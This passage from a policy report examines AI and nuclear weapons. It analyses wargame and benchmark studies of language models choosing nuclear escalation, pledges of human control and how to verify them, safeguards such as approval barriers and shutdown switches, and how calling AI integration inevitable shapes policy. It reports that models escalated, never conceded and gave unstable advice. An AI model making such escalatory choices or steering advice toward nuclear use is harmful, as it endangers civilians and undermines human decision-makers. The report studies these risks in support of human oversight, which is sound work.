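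The figure also counts games, not decisions. Games averaged about 16 turns with two choices per turn, or roughly 31 choices. If every choice independently had a 10% chance of reaching 450 or more, the chance of at least one such choice in a game would be 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96%. Real choices in a crisis are not independent, but the calculation shows that a model can produce a figure like Payne's without favouring nuclear weapons in most turns. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, interprets one of his charts as showing that no model took actions at this level more than 11% of the time.

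Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, once, in a scenario that included a warning of an imminent enemy attack.

### How the rules encouraged escalation

The other two strategic wars came from Payne's accident rule. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and the software raised both to 1000. The forum post objects that Payne includes these actions in his totals and, in one passage, cites them as evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to go to 1000. He corrects this elsewhere in the paper, and stresses that GPT-5.2 stopped short of all-out war.

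The scoring had a larger influence. In each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. A model that made a concession while its opponent kept escalating would therefore lose territory. No model ever chose any of the eight options for giving way, which Payne found "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the scoring may explain much of this.

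Another rule counted a strategic threat as no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had reached 450. Payne wanted to preserve the distinction between threatening and using nuclear weapons, but the rule meant that a strategic threat won more territory after a nuclear strike than before one.

A big enough strike could also end the game before the victim had another turn to retaliate. Payne's models risked mutual destruction if both chose strategic war in the same turn, but a model that struck alone could win. The rules therefore left out much of the deterrent effect of a secure second-strike force.

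The prompts pushed in the same direction. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told each model that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In the regime-survival scenario, he warned of national annihilation and said that "all options must be considered". He also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so some of the "madman" behaviour he found in Gemini may have come from the role. He replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it does not show how any of them would behave under neutral instructions.

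GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it reached 450 in 17% of cases and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won six of eight. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe without time pressure may be dangerous under it. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of other features of the scenarios, since those with deadlines also tended to have more desperate stakes. To support his reading, he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the software did not enforce the deadline.

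Payne's claim that nuclear threats rarely work needs similar care. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, he writes that opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use. The paper gives that figure for all nuclear-level actions, including announcements. For actions at 450 or above, the figure is 18% in the main text and 14% (four of 28 cases) in an appendix. All three figures are low, but the rules penalised a side for backing down, so the results are weak evidence of whether human leaders would back down.

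Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not about the human behaviour that drives real crises. They do not find the models' escalation surprising, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely appear in the models' training data.

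Later training may have the opposite effect. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was restrained because companies train models on human ratings that favour harmless answers. He cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. The Stanford HAI brief offers some support, since the most escalatory model in the 2024 study was the only one without such training.

### Asking each question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. The model advised a real country and chose one of five courses of action: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. There was no opponent, score or second turn.

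The researchers varied the country and the wording, shuffled the answer choices, and gave every model each prompt five times. This produced about 380,000 responses.

Every model chose nuclear force in fewer than 2% of escalation responses, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of responses for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. All the models were well below the 40% expected from random choice, since two of the five options were nuclear. But it is hard to say whether 8% or 23% is high, because Jensen and colleagues did not give the scenarios to human experts.

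GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It reached 450 in all of Payne's deadline games but almost never chose nuclear force in the benchmark. Part of the difference is that a long game offers many chances to cross a line once. The benchmark also had no opponent to beat and gave no points for escalating. To learn how a model would behave, a military would have to test it with the instructions, documents and time limits the military would actually use, because neither result is the model's "true" attitude to nuclear weapons.

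In the benchmark, the wording of the question affected how often some models made nuclear choices. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the rate of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The rate did not change significantly for the other five models.

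Changing the country mattered more. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences are not necessarily bias, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a smaller sample of answers about China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model might also overestimate how readily North Korea would use nuclear weapons. An American analyst who used that model to predict North Korea's next move could then wrongly conclude that an attack was coming.

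Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

The fixed answer options also distorted the results. Only one of the five escalation options was restraint. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. The problem was worst in the arms control scenarios, where the only choices were to cooperate or not. The models rejected both in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation instead. GLM and Gemini had declined to cooperate in about 70% of the main arms control responses, which looks less hostile if many of those responses meant that they would cooperate if the other side did.

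Even so, those scenarios show that a model's caution in a crisis may not extend to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation, but it declined arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight almost always advised states without nuclear weapons against building them.

### What the models' answers mean for AI-enabled use

None of this is evidence that states will delegate launch decisions to AI. In Payne's games, a researcher gave the models that authority, whereas a government would have to choose to do so. Payne agrees, saying in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." If anything, his results are a reason against delegation, since a leader who read them would be less inclined to trust a model with the decision.

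These results matter more for advice. Payne pointed out to Axios that models already help human strategists make decisions, and the benchmark tests a similar task. Its most worrying result is that a model's advice often changed when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

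Suppose a staff officer asks a model about a crisis once and passes the answer on to the president. In about a quarter of cases like those in the benchmark, chance could determine whether the answer included a nuclear threat or strike, and the president would have no way of knowing. Asking five times and reporting any disagreement would be a simple precaution, but it would not catch a model that was consistently wrong. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most stable of the eight models on escalation, giving five matching answers for 72% of prompts, and it also chose nuclear force most often.

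All the models in both studies are now out of date, and newer ones may be steadier or more restrained. But better reasoning alone would not fix a badly framed question. A model that finds the winning strategy under Payne's rules will escalate, and a more capable model might find it sooner.

These studies don't show how people would use a model's advice in a nuclear crisis. If a model suggests a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, the danger depends on whether advisers reject the suggestion or come to see the idea as normal. Kahn and colleagues measured how often cadets accepted bad advice about identifying aircraft, a much simpler task than judging a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing whether models' tendencies change the decisions of the people who use them. A wargame could do this by giving only some human teams an AI adviser, then comparing how often teams with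 and without one threatened or used nuclear weapons.

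## Whether promises of human control can be verified

Seven of the nine nuclear states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. Nobody has yet worked out how one state could verify that another is keeping such a promise. A government can test how its own staff handle advice from a machine, but it can't test a rival's staff, so it has to decide how far to believe what the rival promises.

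### What the nuclear states have promised

In January 2021 an American commission on AI and national security recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Governments that later made such statements worded them differently. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements. Several come from papers for the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where the five nuclear states the treaty recognises explain their conduct to the other members.

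| Statement | What people must control | Covers the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | "execution of decisions by the President" | No |
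| China's white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | No |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | All nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
| Russia's report to the same conference | "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" for human judgement | Unclear |
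| Pakistan's submission to the UN | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No |

Biden and Xi affirmed the "need" to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is weaker than promising to maintain it. Their statement covers only the decision itself, so a state could give software every earlier step, from reading the satellite data to ranking the options, and still comply.

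In section 1638, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This covers only the steps after the president's decision, so it protects the role of the launch crews but not the quality of the warning that reaches the president. It is also a statement of policy that carries no penalty. Su and colleagues mention a 2023 bill that would have barred the use of government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, and such a ban would have given auditors spending to check.

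The 2022 joint paper is much broader because it covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision, and "informing" brings in warning, intelligence and advice. Its scope depends on which actions are "critical", and the three governments have never listed them. In May 2026 the Trump administration kept "informing and executing" but dropped "all actions critical to". The older wording requires a person for every critical action, while a single officer somewhere in the warning process might be enough to satisfy the newer one. The change may only be shorthand, since the administration was reaffirming an existing policy.

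It is hard to name anything that would clearly violate Russia's statement, even though it sounds sweeping. Perimeter would comply as long as a person was in the bunker. Kimball notes that, in the same report, the Russian government called its approach "an immutable constant". The commander of Russia's missile forces had been more cautious in December 2024. Su and colleagues quote him as calling it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons. His reason, that the AI his forces were introducing for routine work was not yet "fully studied and worked out", would no longer apply once they had finished studying it.

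Pakistan supported the principle of human control and urged all nuclear states to endorse it, without quite making a promise about its own weapons. But it also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 Seoul summit on military AI, which repeats the "informing and executing" wording, so on paper it has accepted a wider principle than India or China.

The United States also tried to put that wording into a 2023 political declaration on military AI, but took it out while seeking other governments' support. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected, partly because they feared that insisting on human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

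### How the nuclear states voted

The most ambitious text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which member states adopted on 1 December. They demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not those systems contain AI, and urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and under this one each nuclear state decides what to tell others about how it keeps control.

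The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. No nuclear state voted in favour. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among those against, and China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining.

These votes don't show that the states plan to automate launch. Britain and France voted against a text that cites their own pledge. The United States probably objected to the UN having any say. Explaining its vote against a companion resolution on military AI more broadly, it said that it "will reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. American policy on UN oversight thus reversed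 within a year, while the promise to keep a human in the loop remained in place through a change of president. Still, a state that won't let others help define its promise is unlikely to allow inspections to check that it is keeping it.

Diplomacy in 2026 did not bring inspection any closer. The NPT conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. Kimball said in July that UN exchanges on military AI had been inconclusive, and the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear states about how to put human control into practice. Nuclear-weapon states consulted one another in the autumn, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, still presents "operational safeguards" as something future agreements must provide.

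In early November Mexico's foreign minister said that his country was promoting an initiative to stop AI from making decisions on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026). Later that month, UN talks on autonomous weapons of all kinds produced a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, though Russian opposition had weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear states, all of which had boycotted the meeting, to ensure human control (WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

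### Why a rival can't simply look

Inspectors in nuclear arms control usually count or measure physical things. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off, and both sides could accept the reading. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers' methods for working out what happens inside neural networks do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

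To verify a ban on delegation, inspectors might only need to know whether the system can launch without a person, not how the network works. Even that is difficult to establish. Suppose Russia let American inspectors read the code of its launch system, and they found a step at which the program waits for an officer's approval. They would still have to confirm that the system actually ran this code. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole program, would help because it changes if anyone alters a single line. But the inspectors would have to trust the machine that calculated it, and they would have to return after every legitimate update. Between visits, a technician could install a different version, and satellites could not detect the change.

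A state might not need to alter the software if its system, like Perimeter or Lowther and McGiffin's dead hand, had a switch for use in a crisis. Peacetime inspectors would find the system off or in manual mode, and an officer could change the setting in seconds after they left.

Inspectors would see only the sites that their hosts chose to show them. Finding an officer on duty in one bunker does not rule out a second system somewhere else. Soviet arms negotiators could have honestly denied that Perimeter existed, because their government had not told them about it.

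States have good reasons to refuse even this much access. The details that would reassure a rival would also help it attack. They include which links carry the launch order, who takes over if the leader dies, and what pattern of signals the warning software treats as an attack. AI makes disclosure riskier because someone who knows how a model works and what data trained it can design false signals to fool it. In December 2025, José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender wrote in *Arms Control Today* about an "AI-induced transparency paradox" in nuclear command. Kimball, whose proposed safeguards include keeping AI tools physically apart from launch systems, refers to that article for further discussion of his proposals.

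Promises about "informing" are harder still to check. An inspector would have to trace every report that might reach the president to the person or program that wrote it, and even the government may not be able to do this. If Shanahan is right that a language model's summary can end up in a nuclear assessment without a label, a state could break its promise without knowing it, so even a sincere assurance would be little evidence that the state had kept its promise.

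### How much a check has to prove

A check can be useful without being conclusive. In the trust version of the payoff game, a state should hold back if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. Suppose it starts at 40%, and then sees some piece of evidence. Let *a* be the chance of seeing that evidence if people control the rival's launch system, and *b* the chance of seeing it if a machine does. The state's new confidence is:

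0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6*b*)

The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| Evidence | Chance if people control launch | Chance if a machine does | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival declares that people are in control | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| Inspectors find nothing wrong at one site | 95% | 50% | 56% |
| The rival takes its missiles off alert | 60% | 20% | 67% |

The declaration barely changes confidence that humans control launch, because a state that had automated launch would probably make the same declaration. The inspection raises that confidence above 50% even though it misses half of all violations. Taking missiles off alert is the strongest evidence of the three. Many honest states would not do it, but a state that had automated launch to gain speed would be much less willing to give that speed up.

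### Declarations and talks

By this measure, the existing pledges are weak evidence that a rival keeps humans in control of its nuclear weapons. Some experts whom Su and colleagues cite go further and consider such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and a framework to govern them.

Declarations have some value inside the country that makes them. Legislators can ask whether the armed forces are complying, an officer can cite the policy when objecting to a new system, and a leader who wants to abandon the policy may have to explain why. Kimball doesn't think that is enough, because governments can change their policies. He wants states to submit regular reports to a standing group of government experts, describing the AI tools in their command systems and what they have done to reduce the risks.

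Outside analysts could compare those reports with budgets, contracts and testimony, and might catch a false one. The government that disclosed the most would therefore face the closest scrutiny. In any country, analysts would miss a secret system funded by a secret budget.

Talks about procedure could at least show whether two governments mean the same thing by human control. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states first identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, then work out how those risks could arise in each command function. American officials could ask their Chinese counterparts, for instance, whether a person looks at the original sensor data before a warning reaches the chairman of the Central Military Commission. The Americans could not check the answer. But lying consistently through years of detailed questions is harder than issuing one false statement,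 and honest answers would clear up misunderstandings.

Su and colleagues also see a model in two US-Soviet agreements, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. Both dealt with how forces behaved rather than what they owned. A captain can see whether a foreign warship is keeping its distance, so this kind of agreement needs no inspectors. A modern version might forbid sending AI-guided drones against early-warning radars or missile bases. The targeted country would notice a violation, though it might struggle to prove who was responsible. Such an agreement would not reveal what happened inside a command post.

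### Keeping AI away from the launch system

Kimball proposes that AI used in early warning and launch systems stay "physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority". The warning computer would have no cable or radio link to the equipment that sends launch orders, so a person would have to read its results on a screen and then act.

This proposal is the most like traditional arms control, because inspectors could look for a cable directly connecting the systems, including one that engineers had installed by accident while joining two networks. In practice, it is hard to imagine any nuclear state letting foreigners into the rooms they would need to inspect, so a state's own inspectors would have to do most of the checking. The Pentagon's plan to connect nuclear command to JADC2 also conflicts with this proposal.

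Physical separation does not prevent a person from believing a false warning on a screen. Inspectors also could not verify Kimball's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting by looking for a cable or by examining a list of targets, which looks the same whether a planner or a program drew it up.

A rule that applied only to AI would also miss automatic launch systems that don't use it. The automatic trigger that Surikov described to Hines in 1993 needed sensors and a stored order, but no AI. A state could build one today and truthfully say that no AI had any connection to its missiles. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every automatic route to a launch. The General Assembly's resolution does so, but section 1638, which refers to "artificial intelligence efforts", apparently does not.

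Su and colleagues also suggest steps to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles. Compliance would be easier to check than with a ban on launch software, because satellites can photograph the submarines and shore facilities that a weapon like Poseidon needs. But these steps would not affect who controls the missiles.

### Fail-safe reviews

Under its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States carried out a fail-safe review, an independent search for ways that its own systems could cause an unintended or unauthorised launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct a new kind of review that accounts for AI, because AI undermines assumptions that guided the old ones. Past reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended, that engineers could test it adequately before anyone relied on it, and that human judgement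 was central to the decision.

Reviewers with full access, unlike foreign inspectors, could trace a warning back through every program that had handled it and find out whether the same model interprets both the satellite and the radar data. They could also put a false attack into a copy of the system and see whether the officers on duty caught it. This kind of review is the only proposal likely to show whether people really control the information behind a decision.

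A review would not stop a leader who had chosen to automate launch, because the reviewers work for the leader's government. A rival would also learn little from it, since the findings would be secret. The rival still has a strong interest in the review, because it would probably be the target of an accidental launch. Governments could share their review methods while keeping the findings secret. Su and colleagues suggest that states which already cooperate develop a common way to assess AI risks, and compare this to past cooperation on coded locks.

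An honest review might also find problems that are expensive to fix or that embarrass the commanders who approved the system. That is a reason to make reviewers independent of those commanders and to repeat the review whenever an important model changes. A review every ten years made sense for hardware that stayed the same for decades, but it would miss most of the changes an AI supplier makes to its software between reviews.

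### Automated barriers

Kimball also wants states to build "tripwires" or "firebreaks" into their command systems, which would block any step towards nuclear use or escalation that a person had not approved. For example, if a planning program tried to send an instruction to a missile unit, the barrier would hold the message until an officer released it with a separate code. Su and colleagues consider a more drastic measure, a shutdown mechanism for nuclear systems. They would model it on a commitment AI companies made in 2024 to have what amounts to a kill switch for models whose risks prove intolerable.

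A barrier would catch software that exceeded its authority, whether because of a fault or an intruder, but not a bad recommendation that an officer had approved. Its records would show how often software exceeded its authority. If officers had to release dozens of harmless messages every day, they would probably start approving them without reading them, so designers would have to reserve the barrier for the few steps that matter.

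The harder problem is that nuclear weapons must "always" work when ordered and "never" be used otherwise, and these requirements conflict. An enemy that learned how to trip the barrier could use it to stop retaliation, and a shutdown switch would be an even better target. Commanders would therefore insist on an override and on keeping the design secret. Both precautions are sensible, but they would prevent a rival from confirming that the barrier worked or even existed. Barriers are worth building because they protect the state that builds them, but they should not count for much in a treaty.

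### Alert levels that others can see

States can use satellites to count each other's missile launchers, but not to inspect software. Kimball thinks that states could verify a freeze on the number of strategic launchers from a distance. By his figures, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, and China has about 550, including silos that are still empty.

Satellites cannot show who may order a launch, but they can show some of the conditions that make a rapid launch possible. A state could keep its mobile missiles in their garrisons or store warheads away from their missiles. Refitting the warheads would take time, and the trucks and cranes might be visible. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, and changes like these would be the most convincing sign that they had.

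Unlike the other proposals, storing warheads away from their missiles would reduce the danger even if a state lied about who controlled launch. A machine cannot fire a warhead that is in a bunker ten kilometres from its missile. People would have hours to discover that a warning was false.

Taking missiles off alert has serious limits. Satellites cannot tell whether a missile in a closed silo is ready to fire, so a promise to take silo missiles off alert means little unless crews remove the warheads or some other essential part. Submarines on patrol would have to stay armed and hidden, because their ability to survive an attack is what allows other forces to come off alert. In a crisis, the first state to put its warheads back might gain an advantage, and each side would watch the other for signs of it. This would frighten a state without reliable submarines. Some states may be moving in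 the opposite direction. Su and colleagues cite analysts who think India is building up its ability to launch on warning, partly by sealing Agni missiles in canisters, which allows crews to fit the warheads in advance.

### Whether a ban on delegation needs checking at all

Promises of human control do not need to be verified if no state wants to break them. In the safe-restraint version of the payoff game, a state does best by keeping the launch decision with people, whatever its rival does. The United States is close to that position because of its submarines, so it can keep its own promise without proof that Russia is keeping one.

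This is mostly right for states with a secure second strike, and it is a good reason not to delay a ban until someone invents a way to inspect software. But such states would still benefit from knowing what a rival had built. An American president deciding whether to bomb a Russian command post in a conventional war would badly want to know whether a machine was programmed to treat the loss of contact as proof that Russia's leaders were dead. The United States would not need verification to refrain from automating its own arsenal, but verification might keep it from setting off another state's automatic system.

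The argument also works only for the narrowest promise, which is to leave the launch decision to humans. Leaders have little wish to give up that decision, but armed forces have strong reasons to use AI in warning, intelligence and planning, where it saves time and may well improve the results. Self-interest therefore does not keep people in control of the work of "informing" decisions. Pledges that also cover this work address more of the danger, but they are harder to check and more tempting to break.

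Even the narrow ban fails for a leader who expects to die in the first hour of a war. North Korea has made no pledge, it voted against the General Assembly's resolution, and its law provides for automatic retaliation. Kim Jong Un would gain from delegation whatever his rivals did. Inspections would put him in more danger, because inspectors would learn where his command posts are and how his orders reach the missiles, which an enemy planning to kill him would most want to know. Reducing his fear of an attack would help more than demanding access, although he could not easily verify a promise not to attack him either.

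If such a leader did accept a ban on machine authority, he might turn to pre-delegation, which gives officers standing permission to fire. Nearly all the existing pledges would allow this. A colonel with that permission is a human in the loop, and would arguably satisfy the Biden-Xi statement as well as a president would. Whether the ban made the world safer would then depend on the colonel's judgment.

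The other exception is a state that wants its automation known because it hopes to frighten an opponent into giving way. It would break the promise openly, so other governments would need inspectors only to find out whether the automation was real. The secrecy that lets a state hide automation would also let it claim automation it didn't have. But inspections good enough to expose a bluff could also confirm a real threat, giving the state proof it would otherwise lack.

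A state might also keep its promise of human control until a crisis. If its leader then switched a launch system to automatic mode and publicly announced it, thirty years of earlier inspections could have found no violation because none had yet occurred.

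## How calling it inevitable affects policy

Governments predict what their rivals will build partly from what experts say is coming. In August 2025, Wired reported that nuclear experts considered the mixing of AI and nuclear weapons inevitable. The report came from a three-day meeting in Chicago that July, where about 60 nuclear experts and 20 Nobel laureates drew up recommendations for preventing nuclear war.

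### What the experts in Chicago predicted

About a dozen experts told Wired's reporter that AI would inevitably become part of nuclear systems and probably already had, according to *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the reporter's companion essay for Angry Planet. One of them, Mallory Stewart, a former assistant secretary of state for arms control, regarded this as already done but was less sure what it would mean. Bob Latiff, a retired Air Force major general, said AI was "like electricity" and "going to find its way into everything".

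These experts predict that AI will be integrated into nuclear systems. PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project*, a summary of the Wired report, adds that they seemed to agree that people should control decisions about nuclear weapons. The Nobel Laureate Assembly's closing declaration (2025) asked nuclear states to strengthen human control, allow more time for decisions and involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force. The two-person request goes further than any official pledge, since an American president can order a launch alone.

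Latiff's comparison of AI to electricity supports the claim that AI will be integrated into nuclear systems, but not the claim that it will be given authority to launch. Every launch system has used electricity, and this has not taken the launch decision away from people. Warhead designers also take great care to keep stray current away from the detonators, which shows that engineers can keep a widespread technology out of particular places.

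Some retellings lost the distinction. Tangermann wrote in Futurism's *Experts Warn That AI Is Getting Control of Nuclear Weapons* that the experts seemed to agree an AI would sooner or later "get hold of nuclear codes". Tangermann found it hard to pin down why this had to be true, possibly because the experts were predicting something else. PC Gamer's article was more careful and referred to "parts of nuclear launch systems", but its headline still mentioned AI "controlling our nukes". Some readers will have seen only Wired's headline, because the University of Chicago's news page entry, *Nuclear experts say mixing AI and nuclear weapons is inevitable* (2025), contains nothing else. "Mixing" could mean anything from sorting radar data to ordering a strike.

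### A reason to move first

A government that believes machines will inevitably control nuclear launch may decide to automate first. The 2019 proposal for an American "dead hand" used this reasoning. Al-Sibai, in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*, quotes its claim that the imagery of films such as *The Terminator* "is quickly becoming reality". The Pentagon's AI chief rejected the proposal, so it doesn't show that the argument succeeds in changing policy.

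Similar reasoning has been more successful in general AI policy. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this as typical of how American politicians use the race to argue against regulation. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the China specialist Samm Sacks says it is "an open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. But Cruz was talking about rules for companies, and a country can race to build better models without connecting any of them to its nuclear weapons.

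Calling AI-enabled nuclear weapons use inevitable can also make it more likely by changing what rivals expect of each other. In the trust version of the payoff game, a state should hold back from automating only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. If expert predictions lowered that confidence from 60% to 45%, the state should automate, even though nobody had built anything new. In the other two versions, the predictions would not change the state's best choice. Talk of inevitability is therefore most dangerous when states would rather hold back but barely trust their rivals to do the same.

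### Experiments on races and predictions

Telling people about a race does not necessarily make them want their country to win it. For GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article. A version urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China did little to change opinions. Agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27% among those who read a version that quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.

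A third version gave the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone, and had no clear effect. The result may therefore depend on the messenger or the wording. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of claiming there is a race, because every participant read that claim.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people act differently when they think someone has predicted their choice. Each participant could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second. Yet 41% to 45% of participants took only the second box when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared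 with 15% to 26% when a random device had filled the box.

In invented scenarios about jobs and phone data, people made the equivalent choice 11% of the time when given no prediction, 27% when an AI made one and 37% when a human expert did. The last figure is the most relevant here because the people calling nuclear AI inevitable are human experts. Some officials who keep hearing that their country will adopt a system may likewise stop thinking of refusal as an option.

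Naito and Shirado also report that predictions became self-fulfilling over five rounds, with accuracy rising from 51% to 59% although the supposed AI never changed its method. But the rise came from participants for whom the second box was empty every time and who increasingly took both. They may just have learned that the second box was empty. The result also may not apply to governments, which argue about a decision for years, because the participants played alone for a few dollars.

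In an even smaller test, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of an online group estimated the chances of cooperation between the United States and China, about half of them after imagining a crisis over an AI breakthrough. The scenario may have made cooperation seem more likely. The sample is far too small to settle anything, but the result suggests that a frightening forecast can raise expectations of cooperation as well as lower them.

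### Resignation

People who believe an outcome is certain may stop trying to prevent it. The closest test of this idea concerns bias in business software. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) asked about 500 Americans with management experience whether a company should adopt AI in two cases, one about hiring and one about lending. Between the cases, some participants read an essay arguing that nobody could fully remove bias from AI, others read one arguing that a biased algorithm might still be fairer than the people it replaced, and the rest read nothing.

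The fatalistic essay lowered recommendations to adopt the AI by 0.28 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. People who read it were also less likely to use information about how the existing human process performed, even when that information was one click away and would have shown that the humans were more biased.

So the managers who read that a flaw was unavoidable rejected the technology rather than resigning themselves to it. But the essay also argued against using AI, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from its fatalism. The essay also called AI's *faults* inevitable, while the experts in Chicago called its *adoption* inevitable. A general who hears that AI will always make mistakes has a reason to keep it out of early warning, but has a reason to stop objecting if told that it will be adopted anyway. Probably only the loss of interest in alternatives carries over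 from the study.

There appears to be no published experiment on whether calling AI inevitable changes support for regulating it. Experiments on other wording show only that framing can matter. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues) found that people who read about AI as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than people who read about it as social progress. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. Pandora's box is close to a metaphor for inevitability, since nobody can put the contents back, but it also suggests danger, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

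### Safeguards

Accepting that something will happen can also be the first step in preparing for it. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* starts from the premise that states will "inevitably" explore AI for nuclear weapon systems, then turns to managing the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* also takes integration as its starting point. It proposes that the Pentagon, STRATCOM and the agency responsible for American warheads write a common standard for assessing AI, and that the Pentagon's AI office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where officials decide on modernisation.

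Stewart reasons similarly. She told the Wired reporter that governments should put in as much "risk reduction and resilience" as they can and keep re-evaluating the technology, but that cutting AI off entirely would also be a problem.

Asking how to integrate AI safely is the most useful response to a forecast of integration, even if the forecast isn't strictly true. Reviewers can test a warning system for shared errors whether its arrival was inevitable or only likely. But someone who starts with how to add AI safely may never ask whether a particular system needs it at all, and sometimes the safest choice is to keep the old software.

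### Bargaining only over the launch decision

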